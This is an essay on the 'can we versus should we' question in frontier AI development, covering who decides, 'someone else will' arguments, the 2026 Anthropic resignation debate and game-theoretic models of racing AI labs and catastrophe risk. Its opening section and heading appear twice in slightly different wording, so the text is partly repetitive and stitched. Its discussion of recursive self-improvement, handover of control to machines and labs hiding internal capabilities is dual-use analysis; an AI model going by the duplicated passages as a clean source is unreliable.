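# "Can We" Versus "Should We" in AI Development, and How Commercial Incentives Shape Safety Practices

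## What "can we" and "should we" ask, and why the contrast is disputed

"Can we build it?" is a question of feasibility that engineers usually answer by trying, but engineering cannot settle "Should we build it?", which depends on what the thing will do and to whom. In artificial intelligence, people mostly put this contrast to the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that develop frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. They advise these companies that feasibility alone does not justify building.

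Hardly anyone thinks the advice is wrong, but people disagree about how much it can influence what companies do. Critics argue that what a company builds, and how carefully, depends less on reflection than on who makes the decision, what rivals are doing and what is profitable. If they are right, anyone who wants to understand a company's safety practices (anything a developer does to reduce harm from a model, such as testing, restricted access or delay) has to examine its commercial incentives at least as closely as its ethics.

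### From Jurassic Park to Microsoft

The best-known version of the contrast comes from the 1993 film *Jurassic Park*, in which a company clones dinosaurs for a theme park. The mathematician Ian Malcolm, played by Jeff Goldblum, complains that the park's scientists cared so much about whether they could do it that they "didn't stop to think if they should". MEL Magazine calls the line more or less the film's cautionary thesis. Malcolm holds much the same opinion in Michael Crichton's novel. In a passage reproduced in LitCharts' *Dr. Ellie Sattler Quotes in Jurassic Park*, he adds that scientists conveniently define the question as pointless. The novel also contains the most familiar objection to the slogan, which Malcolm presents as the scientists' excuse that someone else will do it if they don't.

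Twenty-five years after the film, The Conversation applied Malcolm's line to gene editing, the revival of extinct species, human augmentation and AI. Microsoft took up the contrast around the same time. Its book *The Future Computed* (2018) argued that engineers would need to learn more about the liberal arts, and liberal arts students more about engineering, because ethics, history and psychology would all affect how people develop and manage AI. Microsoft's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Brad Smith, the company's president, said in Berlin after the book came out that the question is not only what computers can do but "what computers should do". He made the phrase a chapter title in a book he co-wrote in 2019. In May 2023, when GPT-4 was newly in public use, he opened *How Do We Best Govern AI?* with it to introduce Microsoft's proposals for regulating the technology.

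The wording changed along the way, and I think few people who repeat it notice.

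## What "can we" and "should we" ask, and why the contrast is disputed

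## What "can we" and "should we" ask, and why the contrast is disputed

"Can we build it?" is a question about feasibility, which engineers usually answer by trying. "Should we build it?" is a question about whether anyone ought to, given what it will do and to whom, and engineering cannot settle it. In artificial intelligence, people mostly raise this contrast with the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that develop frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. They advise these companies that feasibility alone does not justify building something.

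Hardly anyone thinks the advice to ask "should we" is wrong, but people disagree about how much it can influence what companies do. Critics argue that what a company builds, and how carefully, depends less on reflection than on who makes the decision, what rivals are doing and what is profitable. If they are right, understanding a company's safety practices (anything a developer does to reduce harm from a model, such as testing it, restricting access or delaying release) requires looking at its commercial incentives at least as closely as its ethics.

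### From Jurassic Park to Microsoft

The best-known version of the contrast comes from the 1993 film *Jurassic Park*, in which a company clones dinosaurs for a theme park. Ian Malcolm, a mathematician played by Jeff Goldblum, complains that the park's scientists cared so much about whether they could do it that they "didn't stop to think if they should". MEL Magazine calls the line more or less the cautionary thesis of the film, and Malcolm holds much the same opinion in Michael Crichton's novel. In a passage from the novel quoted in LitCharts' *Dr. Ellie Sattler Quotes in Jurassic Park*, he adds that scientists conveniently define the question as pointless. In the novel he also anticipates the most familiar objection to the slogan, that someone else will do it if they don't, which he treats as the scientists' excuse.

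Twenty-five years after the film, The Conversation applied Malcolm's line to gene editing, the revival of extinct species, human augmentation and AI. Microsoft took up the contrast around the same time. Its book *The Future Computed* (2018) argued that engineers would need to learn more about the liberal arts, and liberal arts students more about engineering, because ethics, history and psychology would all matter in developing and managing AI. Brad Smith, the company's president, spoke in Berlin after the book came out, and Microsoft's *Artificial intelligence* reports his view that the question is "what computers should do", not only what they can do. He used the contrast as a chapter title in a book he co-wrote in 2019. In May 2023, soon after GPT-4 became publicly available, he opened *How Do We Best Govern AI?* with it to introduce Microsoft's proposals for regulating AI.

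The wording of the question changed over time. Malcolm asks whether the scientists should have made dinosaurs at all, while Smith assumes computers will be built and asks which tasks they should perform. A company can answer Smith's question in detail for each use without ever considering whether it should build the technology at all.

Still, both men are partly right. Being able to do something is not a reason to do it, and people absorbed in a hard technical problem do lose sight of this (Malcolm's word for the condition is "thintelligence"). Smith adds that timing matters. He recalls that technologists praised social media during the Arab Spring for spreading democracy, and that within about five years others had turned it into a weapon against democracy. It is much easier to change course if people ask early, because by the time the harm is plain, they have built businesses and habits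 on the technology.

### Who "we" are

In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's Superintelligence Labs, published an essay urging humanity to be thoughtful about the future it wants. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistics professor, broadly agreed but, according to Common Dreams, noted that Wang never said that Meta would slow down or that the government should make it. Real deliberation, Fithian wrote, "would mean taking power out of industry leaders' hands".

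His complaint applies to the slogan generally. When a chief executive says "we should", perhaps a few dozen people are making a decision that everyone else will live with. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said in interviews that colleagues there described the next year or two as the time when Anthropic and its competitors "decide the fate of humanity" (repeated in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*). A company whose staff talk like that may be asking "should we" very seriously, but it is still asking on behalf of people who never appointed it.

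Smith has the best reply. He wrote in 2023 that the guardrails for AI "should not be left to technology companies alone", that designers are not accountable unless the law binds them, and that a new government agency should license highly capable models. On this view, the public should decide the question, and a company's own reflection is only one part of the answer. That seems right, but it concedes most of Fithian's argument, because the company decides until the licensing agency exists. The question is still worth asking, but Fithian's point is a reason to replace "we" with a specific actor, as in "Should Meta train this model?" or "Should Congress let it?"

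### When, to whom and after which tests

Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher who directs the Applied Ethics Center at UMass Boston, argues that people should adopt AI piecemeal rather than accept or refuse it as a whole. In *AI dominance is not inevitable. The argument is both misleading and exaggerated*, an essay in ThePrint, he sees promise in work on protein structure but notes that AI predictions of which Covid-19 cases would become severe failed badly. He also asks what could justify giving up the college essay.

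Eisikovits is writing about the people who adopt AI, but his point applies more strongly to those who develop it, because a developer makes a long series of decisions about a single model. It decides whether to train the model, whether to deploy it internally, and whether to release it. Internal deployment means using the model for the company's own work, including research on later models, before or without release. Release means making the model available outside the company, either to everyone or to selected users. A developer can withdraw a released model that it runs on its own servers, but not an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

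Large developers also publish safety frameworks, which are policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model has them. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards, such as filters, access controls and monitoring, to limit misuse or misbehaviour. Very little of this involves a single yes-or-no decision.

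Microsoft's practice supports Eisikovits's argument. Smith reports that the company set up a review programme for sensitive uses in 2019 and had completed roughly 600 reviews by May 2023, almost 150 of them in the last eleven months of that period. Each review led to guidance for that case. Smith does not say how many ended in a refusal, so the figures show that Microsoft was reviewing sensitive uses but are little evidence of restraint.

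A defender of the plain question can reply that a few of the decisions really are close to yes or no, and that they come early. For example, Coxon asked his fellow researchers whether to start training a superintelligent system by reinforcement learning (training by reward) "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". By the time a review board considers a customer's use of a model, the company has already spent the money to train it. Dozens of sensible decisions about access can follow a decision to build that nobody examined in its own right. Eisikovits is right about most of what developers decide, but case-by-case review starts too late to examine the decision to build.

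### "Someone else will"

Anthropic holds a careful version of the argument that Malcolm mocked. In June 2026 the company wrote about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own more capable successors. It said that slowing this process would be good, but not if that "lets the least cautious actors catch up", as Olson quotes it in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* Coxon describes his former colleagues' view more bluntly. In posts that Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reprints, he wrote that they don't trust anyone else to be responsible and so feel obliged to build it, dangerous as it is.

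Written out in full, the argument needs more steps than people usually give it:

1. Someone will build the system, whatever any one company does.
2. If this company stops, a rival will get there at about the same time.
3. So this company's restraint changes little about whether, or when, the world gets the system.
4. The rival would be less careful.
5. A company at the frontier can make the outcome safer, through its own conduct and its influence on others, and a company that has dropped out cannot.
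6. By taking part, the company does not speed up the race or make its rivals more reckless.
7. So this company should build the system.

The first three steps are enough to cast doubt on the slogan, because they make a unilateral pause (one company stopping or delaying development or release without assurance that rivals will do the same) look futile. But futility falls well short of a reason to build, and people who say "someone else will" often move from one to the other without arguing for the later steps.

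In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) examine what a person must believe to claim that someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or surpasses humans across a range of tasks. They argue that to think AGI is on the horizon, one must believe that intelligence without biology is possible and that we could recognise it, that the historical process stays much the same over the long term, and that technology will keep advancing exponentially. In their view, to call AGI inevitable, one must be certain of all three. They also describe other futures, in which bottlenecks multiply as fast as innovations or faster, and cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity halves about every thirteen years.

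This shows that certainty is unwarranted. It does not show that AGI is unlikely, and Fisher and Severini don't claim that it does. Some of their sceptical material is also dated. They draw on economists who doubted that AI would get far beyond easy tasks, but by November 2026 Wang wrote that coding was nearly solved and that the remaining gaps were mostly know-how, plumbing and experimentation. Wang's claim is an executive's opinion, not proof, but a reader who wants to resist the "someone else will" argument in late 2026 should probably not rely much on the hope that nobody can.

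Fisher and Severini's other point has lasted better. It builds on a 1993 paper for NASA in which the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge listed the desire for competitive advantage among the forces that would bring about superhuman machines. They argue that people who think AGI is inevitable race because they have an enormous incentive to reach it first. If AGI does become inevitable, that will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. The prediction that "someone else will" build it can therefore help make itself true, because the people it describes are acting on it.

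Knowing that belief in the race is self-fulfilling is of limited help to a single company deciding what to do. If its rivals all believe in the race, they will build, and a chief executive who has read Fisher and Severini still faces those rivals. The claim that a rival will fill the gap can be true of each company individually but false of all of them together, because if they all stopped, no rival would be left to fill it. A race to the bottom, which economists have modeled formally, has this structure. Each firm lowers its safety effort because its rivals might lower theirs, and all end up worse off. The self-fulfilling belief matters most to anyone who can influence several companies at once.

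The later steps look weaker. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) challenge the assumption that a leader does not speed up its rivals. They are writing about the contest between the United States and China, but the same thing happens between companies. Google published the transformer architecture in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and said little about its methods. The release was enough to show that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. These cases suggest that a careful company at the frontier also shows less careful rivals what works. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads have lasted for decades in stealth aircraft and advanced chip lithography, where they depend on factories and tacit skill.

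If knowledge leaks so easily, though, many companies are close enough to the frontier to replace one that stops. The critics' point therefore supports the early steps of the argument, although it weakens the later ones.

Wang, Meta's AI chief, seems to accept that superintelligence, AI far beyond the best humans in every field, will arrive, but to deny that it must do so through unconstrained self-improvement and a "handover" of society to machines. He began his essay of 22 November 2026 by announcing that superintelligence "is arriving". In the same essay he called it "lazy" to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task left is to develop it safely, as TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports. The next day he added that "this path is not inevitable", in a post that ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near,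 Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces. He also thinks a better path probably requires the whole industry to change course, which comes close to granting that one company's restraint would not be enough.

The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* observes that he also does not say whether Meta's own approach belongs to the "default path" he warns against. He does endorse a call by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, for all labs to spend most of their computing power on customers instead of on self-improvement. That would be a real limit on development that shareholders could accept.

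Some critics focus on who gains from the belief in inevitability. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the belief helps companies raise money and gives governments an excuse for doing nothing. Eisikovits also points out that AI companies make money when people adopt their products. These interests are a good reason to check the claim, but they don't show that it is false. Eisikovits's counterexample is more useful. Smartphones seemed a fact of life until evidence of harm to teenagers accumulated and American school districts began to ban them. However, the schools had the authority to impose a ban, and manufacturers kept making phones.

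The inevitability objection holds against a company that expects to prevent a technology by pausing alone, but it does not establish that the company should build it. A technology that is eventually inevitable could still be delayed by a year, which might be very valuable if people used that time to make the system safer.

### People who asked and kept building

Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, worries instead that people inside these companies have already asked "should we" and gone ahead anyway. Anthropic's founders set out to be more safety-conscious than OpenAI, she writes, yet the company keeps building more powerful agents while preparing a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Olson finds its safety efforts "less striking than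 its avowed commitment suggests". She concludes that, under Anthropic's logic, perhaps "nothing could make it stop".

The events that prompted her column began on 8 September 2026, when Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic over three years, and he wrote that neither was acting responsibly. He said the people building AI "earnestly believe" that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He explained that they keep building it because many at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while those at Anthropic had but felt they had to build it first.

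Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (getting such a system to do reliably what people intend) and was "not clearly on track to" do so. He also said that the risk from present models was low, and that he feared superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reads the exchange as evidence of a trap rather than hypocrisy, because each company thinks that stopping would give the lead to whoever worries least about the danger.

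The two statements are strong evidence that asking the question does not settle what a company does. The two men agreed about the danger, though one was leaving and the other was staying. Their statements are weaker evidence about why the work continues. Coxon blames a belief about rivals, and the emphasis on money is largely Olson's. Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He feared for the future, telling Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

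Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, so most of his three years of experience came from OpenAI. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested and that he still holds equity in OpenAI. A financial motive is hard to see, since he criticised both companies. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that some AI enthusiasts nonetheless regard the resignation as part of a coordinated push for regulation that would favour the biggest firms. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admired Coxon's courage but condemned predictions of armageddon as irresponsible.

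Coxon's own case is the best reply to Olson. He and Hubinger held similar beliefs about the danger, but only Coxon quit, so the question evidently can change what a person does. It may also have changed what executives were willing to say. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Within days, leaders of rival labs agreed that development should slow down, which is much easier for a company to say than to do.

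### The case for answering no

Some people accept much of this criticism but still think "should we" is the right question, and they answer no. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw building or deploying superintelligence, halt advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a cabinet-level AI agency, Common Dreams reports. Representative Yassamin Ansari has also called for a pause and a ban. Fithian wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while the United States negotiates an agreement with China. Coxon more tentatively suggests that preventing a global race may require a temporary ban on improving model capabilities.

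Their case starts from the builders' own estimates. Hubinger's figure is above 10%, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whom Sanders cites, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%. These are personal judgements, and nobody has a method for checking them. But if they are even roughly right, a few companies are risking everyone's lives without their consent. A senior researcher at one of those companies also says it has no plan for the central problem. The loss would be irreversible, whereas most of the benefits would still be available after a delay. On those premises, whoever wants to go ahead has to justify doing so.

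This position answers the objections better than its critics tend to acknowledge. A statute specifies who decides. It applies to all domestic competitors, so no company has to pause alone, and it changes the incentives instead of asking people to ignore them. The demand for case-by-case judgement is harder to answer, because legislators would still have to define which training runs count as building superintelligence.

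Opponents reply that advanced AI could help cure diseases and address climate change, so delay would also harm people, and that China would go ahead regardless. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up and supports a temporary global pause, answers that China is worried too and that it is too early to give up on diplomacy. But China dismissed the American executives' warnings in September as "fearmongering", Hindustan Times reports. Others doubt that superintelligence is close. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein sees no risk that it is coming and worries instead about the people who control the technology. Amjad Masad, chief executive of the coding company Replit, expects bottlenecks that will take years to clear. Someone persuaded by either of them has little reason to support a ban on superintelligence, whatever they think of the companies. The two sides disagree mostly about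 how likely a catastrophe is and whether other countries would join a pause or ban.

### Two accounts of commercial incentives

Suppose incentives do much of the deciding. It remains open which way they push, and there are two rival accounts.

On one account, revenue pressure makes companies release too early. A developer spends heavily before it earns anything back, and its investors expect growth. Customers switch to whichever model is currently best. Every week of extra testing delays sales and may let a rival get ahead. The gains from an early release come quickly and go to the company, while the harms are uncertain, come later and fall largely on other people. Managers therefore shorten their tests and relax their rules, even if they would all prefer a slower pace.

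On the other account, safety is worth paying for. Businesses do not want to buy a model that leaks their data or damages their systems. An accident can cost a developer its contracts and bring lawsuits, while a reputation for care attracts customers who would otherwise hesitate. A company that plans beyond the next quarter will therefore invest in safety out of self-interest, even if nobody there asks "should we".

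The two accounts differ most clearly when a sale has an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the sale and so is missing from the price. For example, a developer might sell access to a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, and a subscriber might use it to break into a hospital's network. The developer earns its fee, but the hospital and its patients bear the damage. A filter to block such requests would cost the developer money and irritate honest security researchers whose work it also refused. Unless a court, a regulator or public anger makes the damage costly for the developer, it has little commercial reason to pay for the filter.

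The question "does safety pay?" is therefore too broad. It helps to sort safety practices by who benefits from them and how much time they take.

| Group | Two examples |
|---|---|
| Practices that serve paying customers | Testing that a coding agent does not delete a customer's files; keeping one customer's data out of another's answers |
| Practices that protect outsiders | Refusing to help with break-ins; monitoring accounts for signs of fraud against third parties |
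| Practices that delay revenue | Holding back a finished model for more testing; limiting the first release to a small set of users |

Customers will pay for the practices in the top row, so both accounts predict that companies will adopt them. Protection for outsiders depends on whether someone holds the developer responsible for the harm. Delaying a launch is the hardest practice to sustain under competition, because it hurts the company immediately. Wang says that Meta delayed the launch of its Muse model for months, and cites this as proof that the company puts safety first.

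One practice can belong to more than one group. A filter against cyberattacks protects outsiders, and it also delays revenue if the company holds the model back until the filter works. Postponing a launch may protect customers from a fault that loses their files, or strangers from attacks that the product would help people carry out. The lost sales could be the same in both cases, but the company's customers would have asked for the delay only in the first.

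## What economic models say about competition and safety

Whether a developer gives up sales to be more cautious depends on how much it earns by moving fast and how much an accident would cost it. A hypothetical example with two firms and round numbers illustrates when each choice is more profitable.

### Two firms choosing a speed

Two firms sell similar AI models in a market worth 100. Each must choose to be fast or careful without knowing the other's choice. If both choose the same, they get 50 each. If only one is fast, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. A fast firm has a 25% chance of an accident and a careful firm a 5% chance. An accident costs the firm that has it 40 in refunds, repairs and lost contracts, so the average cost is 10 for a fast firm and 2 for a careful one.

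| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 50 − 2 = 48 | 30 − 2 = 28 |
| Firm is fast | 70 − 10 = 60 | 50 − 10 = 40 |

Suppose two competing firms each choose whether to go fast or be careful. If its rival is careful, a firm earns 60 by going fast and 48 by being careful. If its rival goes fast, the firm earns 40 by going fast and 28 by being careful. Each firm earns 12 more by going fast whatever its rival does, so both go fast and earn 40, when both could have earned 48 by being careful. This is the simplest form of a race to the bottom, and it doesn't require anyone to be stupid or wicked. Both chief executives could ask "should we?" and agree that two careful firms would do better than two fast ones, but each firm would still earn more by going fast.

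This result depends on the numbers chosen, though. Whatever its rival does, a firm that goes fast gains 20 points of the market and adds 20 percentage points to the chance of an accident. If an accident costs the firm L, going fast adds 0.2 × L to its expected costs, which outweighs the gain of 20 once L exceeds 100. Both firms then choose care without being told to. They also choose care if the reward for speed is small enough. With an accident cost of 40, going fast adds 8 to a firm's expected costs, so care is the better choice if speed gains fewer than 8 points of the market (for example, a split of 57 to 43).

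The two accounts of commercial incentives can therefore share one theory of how companies think, because the same profit-seeking firm will race or take care depending on the model's parameters.

### Harm to people outside the sale

So far an accident has hurt only the firm that had it. If each accident also does 400 of harm to outsiders, such as the patients of the hospital in the earlier example, two careful firms impose an expected 40 on outsiders and two fast firms impose 200. Counting everyone, the careful outcome is worth 56 (the firms' 96 less 40) and the fast outcome is worth minus 120 (their 80 less 200). But none of this harm comes out of the firms' earnings, so the numbers in their table don't change, and both would still go fast even if the harm were 4,000 per accident.

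The firms would choose care if they had to pay for part of the harm. A court would need to charge the firm a little over 60 of the 400, which would raise its own accident cost above 100. But the charge has to grow with the reward for speed. If a fast firm could take 90 of the market from a careful one, the court would have to charge the fast firm more than 160.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international review of the scientific evidence, describes this kind of externality as a market failure. It gives the example of a system that lets people create intimate images of others without their consent, causing the victims psychological and social harm. The report adds that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. The example above leaves out this difficulty, since a court can't charge the firm its 60 if nobody knows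 which firm's model did the damage.

The review also notes that extra testing can reduce a company's market share, though it does not estimate by how much. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the review found limited evidence on whether these work in the long term.

### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model of an AI race that later papers build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success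 at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. When teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the derivation is short:

1. A team that cuts its safety level by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ.
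2. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the cut gains it s × e × ε/μ.
3. With n equal teams it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and now it would win with a more dangerous AI. That costs it ε/n.
4. The gain equals the cost when s = μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

When μ (how much capability matters relative to cutting corners) and e (how much teams mind losing) are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If two teams mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5), they choose complete safety. When capability hardly matters and winning depends almost entirely on cutting corners, the only equilibrium has no precautions.

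This is worse than the two-firm example because every team takes the harm into account. No outcome is worse for a team than a disaster, but the teams still risk one because the alternative is to let someone else win.

Two less intuitive results are that more information makes disaster more likely and that adding teams can make it less likely. In the two-team case with μ and e at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% once each team learns its own capability, because weak teams then know that they have to take more risks to win. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, having more teams reduces the chance that a weak team taking large risks comes first. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, the formula gives a 3% chance of disaster for two teams and about 1.3% for five.

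Much of the model's pessimism comes from its assumptions. It assumes that there is one prize, that customers never judge the product, and that the only accident comes after the race, too late for anyone to learn from it. These assumptions may fit a race to build a decisive superintelligence, but they fit the market for coding assistants poorly, since several companies can profit at once and e is presumably well below 1.

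### What helps rivals cooperate

Drug companies also gain from getting to market first, but they don't constantly cut safety to do it. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, suggest the most likely reason is that markets, liability law and regulation already make established industries pay for more of their failures. In the two-firm example, firms in those industries would have an accident cost above 100.

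"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" argues, without equations, that competing developers may invest less in safety than they themselves would like. It gives several reasons to expect that releasing an unsafe product costs a developer less in AI than in other industries. Buyers cannot easily tell how safe a complex model is, so they can't pay more for a safer one. The developer may not know either, and may be overconfident. Many of the people harmed are not customers. A catastrophe could also do more damage than the company could ever pay for, which caps what it stands to lose.

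They then identify five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate, meaning that each invests properly in safety on the understanding that the others will too. Each factor has a counterpart in the payoff table.

| Factor | Counterpart in the two-firm example |
|---|---|
| High trust | How confident each firm is that the other will be careful |
| Shared upside | The 48 each firm earns when both are careful |
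| Low exposure | The loss to a careful firm that meets a fast one, from 48 to 28 |
| Low advantage | The gain to a fast firm that meets a careful one, from 48 to 60 |
| Shared downside | The 40 each firm is left with when both are fast |

Trust does not change a firm's choice in the example, because a firm that is certain its rival will be careful still earns more by going fast (60) than by being careful (48). Trust matters if the firms meet repeatedly. Suppose each stays careful until the other goes fast, after which both go fast for good. Going fast first then earns 60 once and 40 in every later round, while staying careful earns 48 every round. Both firms stay careful if each values the next round at 60% or more of the current one. A firm that expects one decisive breakthrough loses the incentive to stay careful, because it expects no later rounds. Askell and colleagues similarly warn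 that very rapid progress would turn a repeated game into a single one.

The argument that competition tempts developers to cut safety rests mainly on a stated assumption that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. But latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some business scholars think arriving late is more often the better position. If that holds for AI, the temptation to cut safety is weaker to begin with.

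### When one disaster hits every firm

In the two-firm example, a firm loses money only from its own accidents. Suppose instead that an accident at either firm cost both of them 40, for example by scaring customers away from the whole industry. Each firm would still earn more by moving fast, because slowing down wouldn't reduce the damage from its rival's accidents. But two fast firms would earn only 30 each, compared with 46 each for two careful ones, so the race would cost each firm 16 instead of 8. Three papers from 2026 model the extreme case, a catastrophe that ruins everyone, and reach different conclusions about what firms would do.

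*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but slows them down. If the industry's total resources stay fixed but are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though the expected payoff from reaching AGI is negative. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda's explanation: "Because other firms are racing." A firm that dropped out would still suffer a catastrophe caused by another firm, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

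This is probably the best formal account of the behaviour that troubled Olson. It also explains why people who keep building AI might sincerely ask for regulation, since a rule that slows all the firms removes each firm's reason to hurry.

In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number of firms, it can also make AGI safer because firms put some of those resources into safety, but above that number it increases the risk. Limits on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few firms.

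In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful result with a model in which firms can watch each other. Two firms that care only about profit choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no risk of disaster while the leading firm is level with or behind safety knowledge. Once the leader gets ahead, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits may strike at any time.

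If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can settle into advancing no faster than safety knowledge does. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can be an equilibrium. A firm that is far ahead of safety knowledge and values its future profits has a selfish reason to pause, even if its rival keeps advancing, because a larger lead isn't worth the added risk of losing everything. Patience and faster safety research both favour restraint, but a race is still possible even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms.

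The two papers differ largely because of their assumptions about timing. Fudenberg and Koh classify the Chicago model as one in which firms decide once and for all. In their own model, firms can respond to each other, so each knows that if it speeds up today, the other will stop holding back tomorrow. This deterrent works badly when firms can hide their capabilities. In the repeated version of the two-firm example, suppose a firm can go fast for two rounds before its rival notices. It then collects 60 twice, and both firms will stay careful only if each values the next round at about 77% of the current one, up from 60%. Fudenberg and Koh get the same effect from the lag between a model's development inside a company and its release, which is a practical problem because companies deploy models internally, and they conclude that openness about internal capabilities matters.

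### How much slower a common rule would be

Gan (2026) tries to quantify the race between AI labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The paper covers what it calls the takeoff period, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. In the model, three competing labs each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any one lab destroys what all three have at stake, and labs that arrive earlier win a larger share of a commercial prize.

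In the main scenario, the three racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that binds them all and maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. The labs go faster when racing because each bears only part of the danger its speed creates and gains part of the prize from rivals by being early. Gan attributes an average of 65% of the gap between the two outcomes to the prize, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

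Gan calls these numbers illustrative, and they deserve less weight than their precision suggests. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. More importantly, Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that result. The other forces in the model can't make labs go that fast, so the contest has to make up the difference. The model therefore estimates how strong rivalry would have to be to produce such a race, but doesn't test whether it is that strong. If the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes labs spend half their computing power on research.

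The comparison between policies depends less on those inputs. In Gan's model, when one lab alone adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the safety that a common rule would bring. UChicago Harris describes a more favorable response to a credible commitment, in which competitors also slow down and everyone may be better off. Gan warns that rivals' responses depend on how the prize works and may not reinforce restraint. In these models, a unilateral pause can therefore improve safety but does not replace an agreement. How much it achieves depends on how rivals respond, which nobody has measured.

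Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, so each lab gains as much from hurrying as before. Audits could still lead labs to do more safety work. But in the main scenario, making every lab use a quarter of its computing power for safety lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%.

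A more surprising result is that if every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. By this reasoning, the leakage of methods that Arbel and Tokson describe would remove the motive for racing if it were instant and complete. Gan concedes that in practice labs publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals read whatever they publish.

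### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else to

The models discussed so far concern the speed of development, while *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models the decision to release a product. Two firms each have a product that may be unsafe, and each can launch it now or test it for a period and decide later. Launching reveals for certain whether the product is safe, whereas testing catches an unsafe product only some of the time. If a launched product proves unsafe, the firm withdraws the product and pays for part of the harm. The first firm to launch a safe product keeps more than half the market when the other firm enters.

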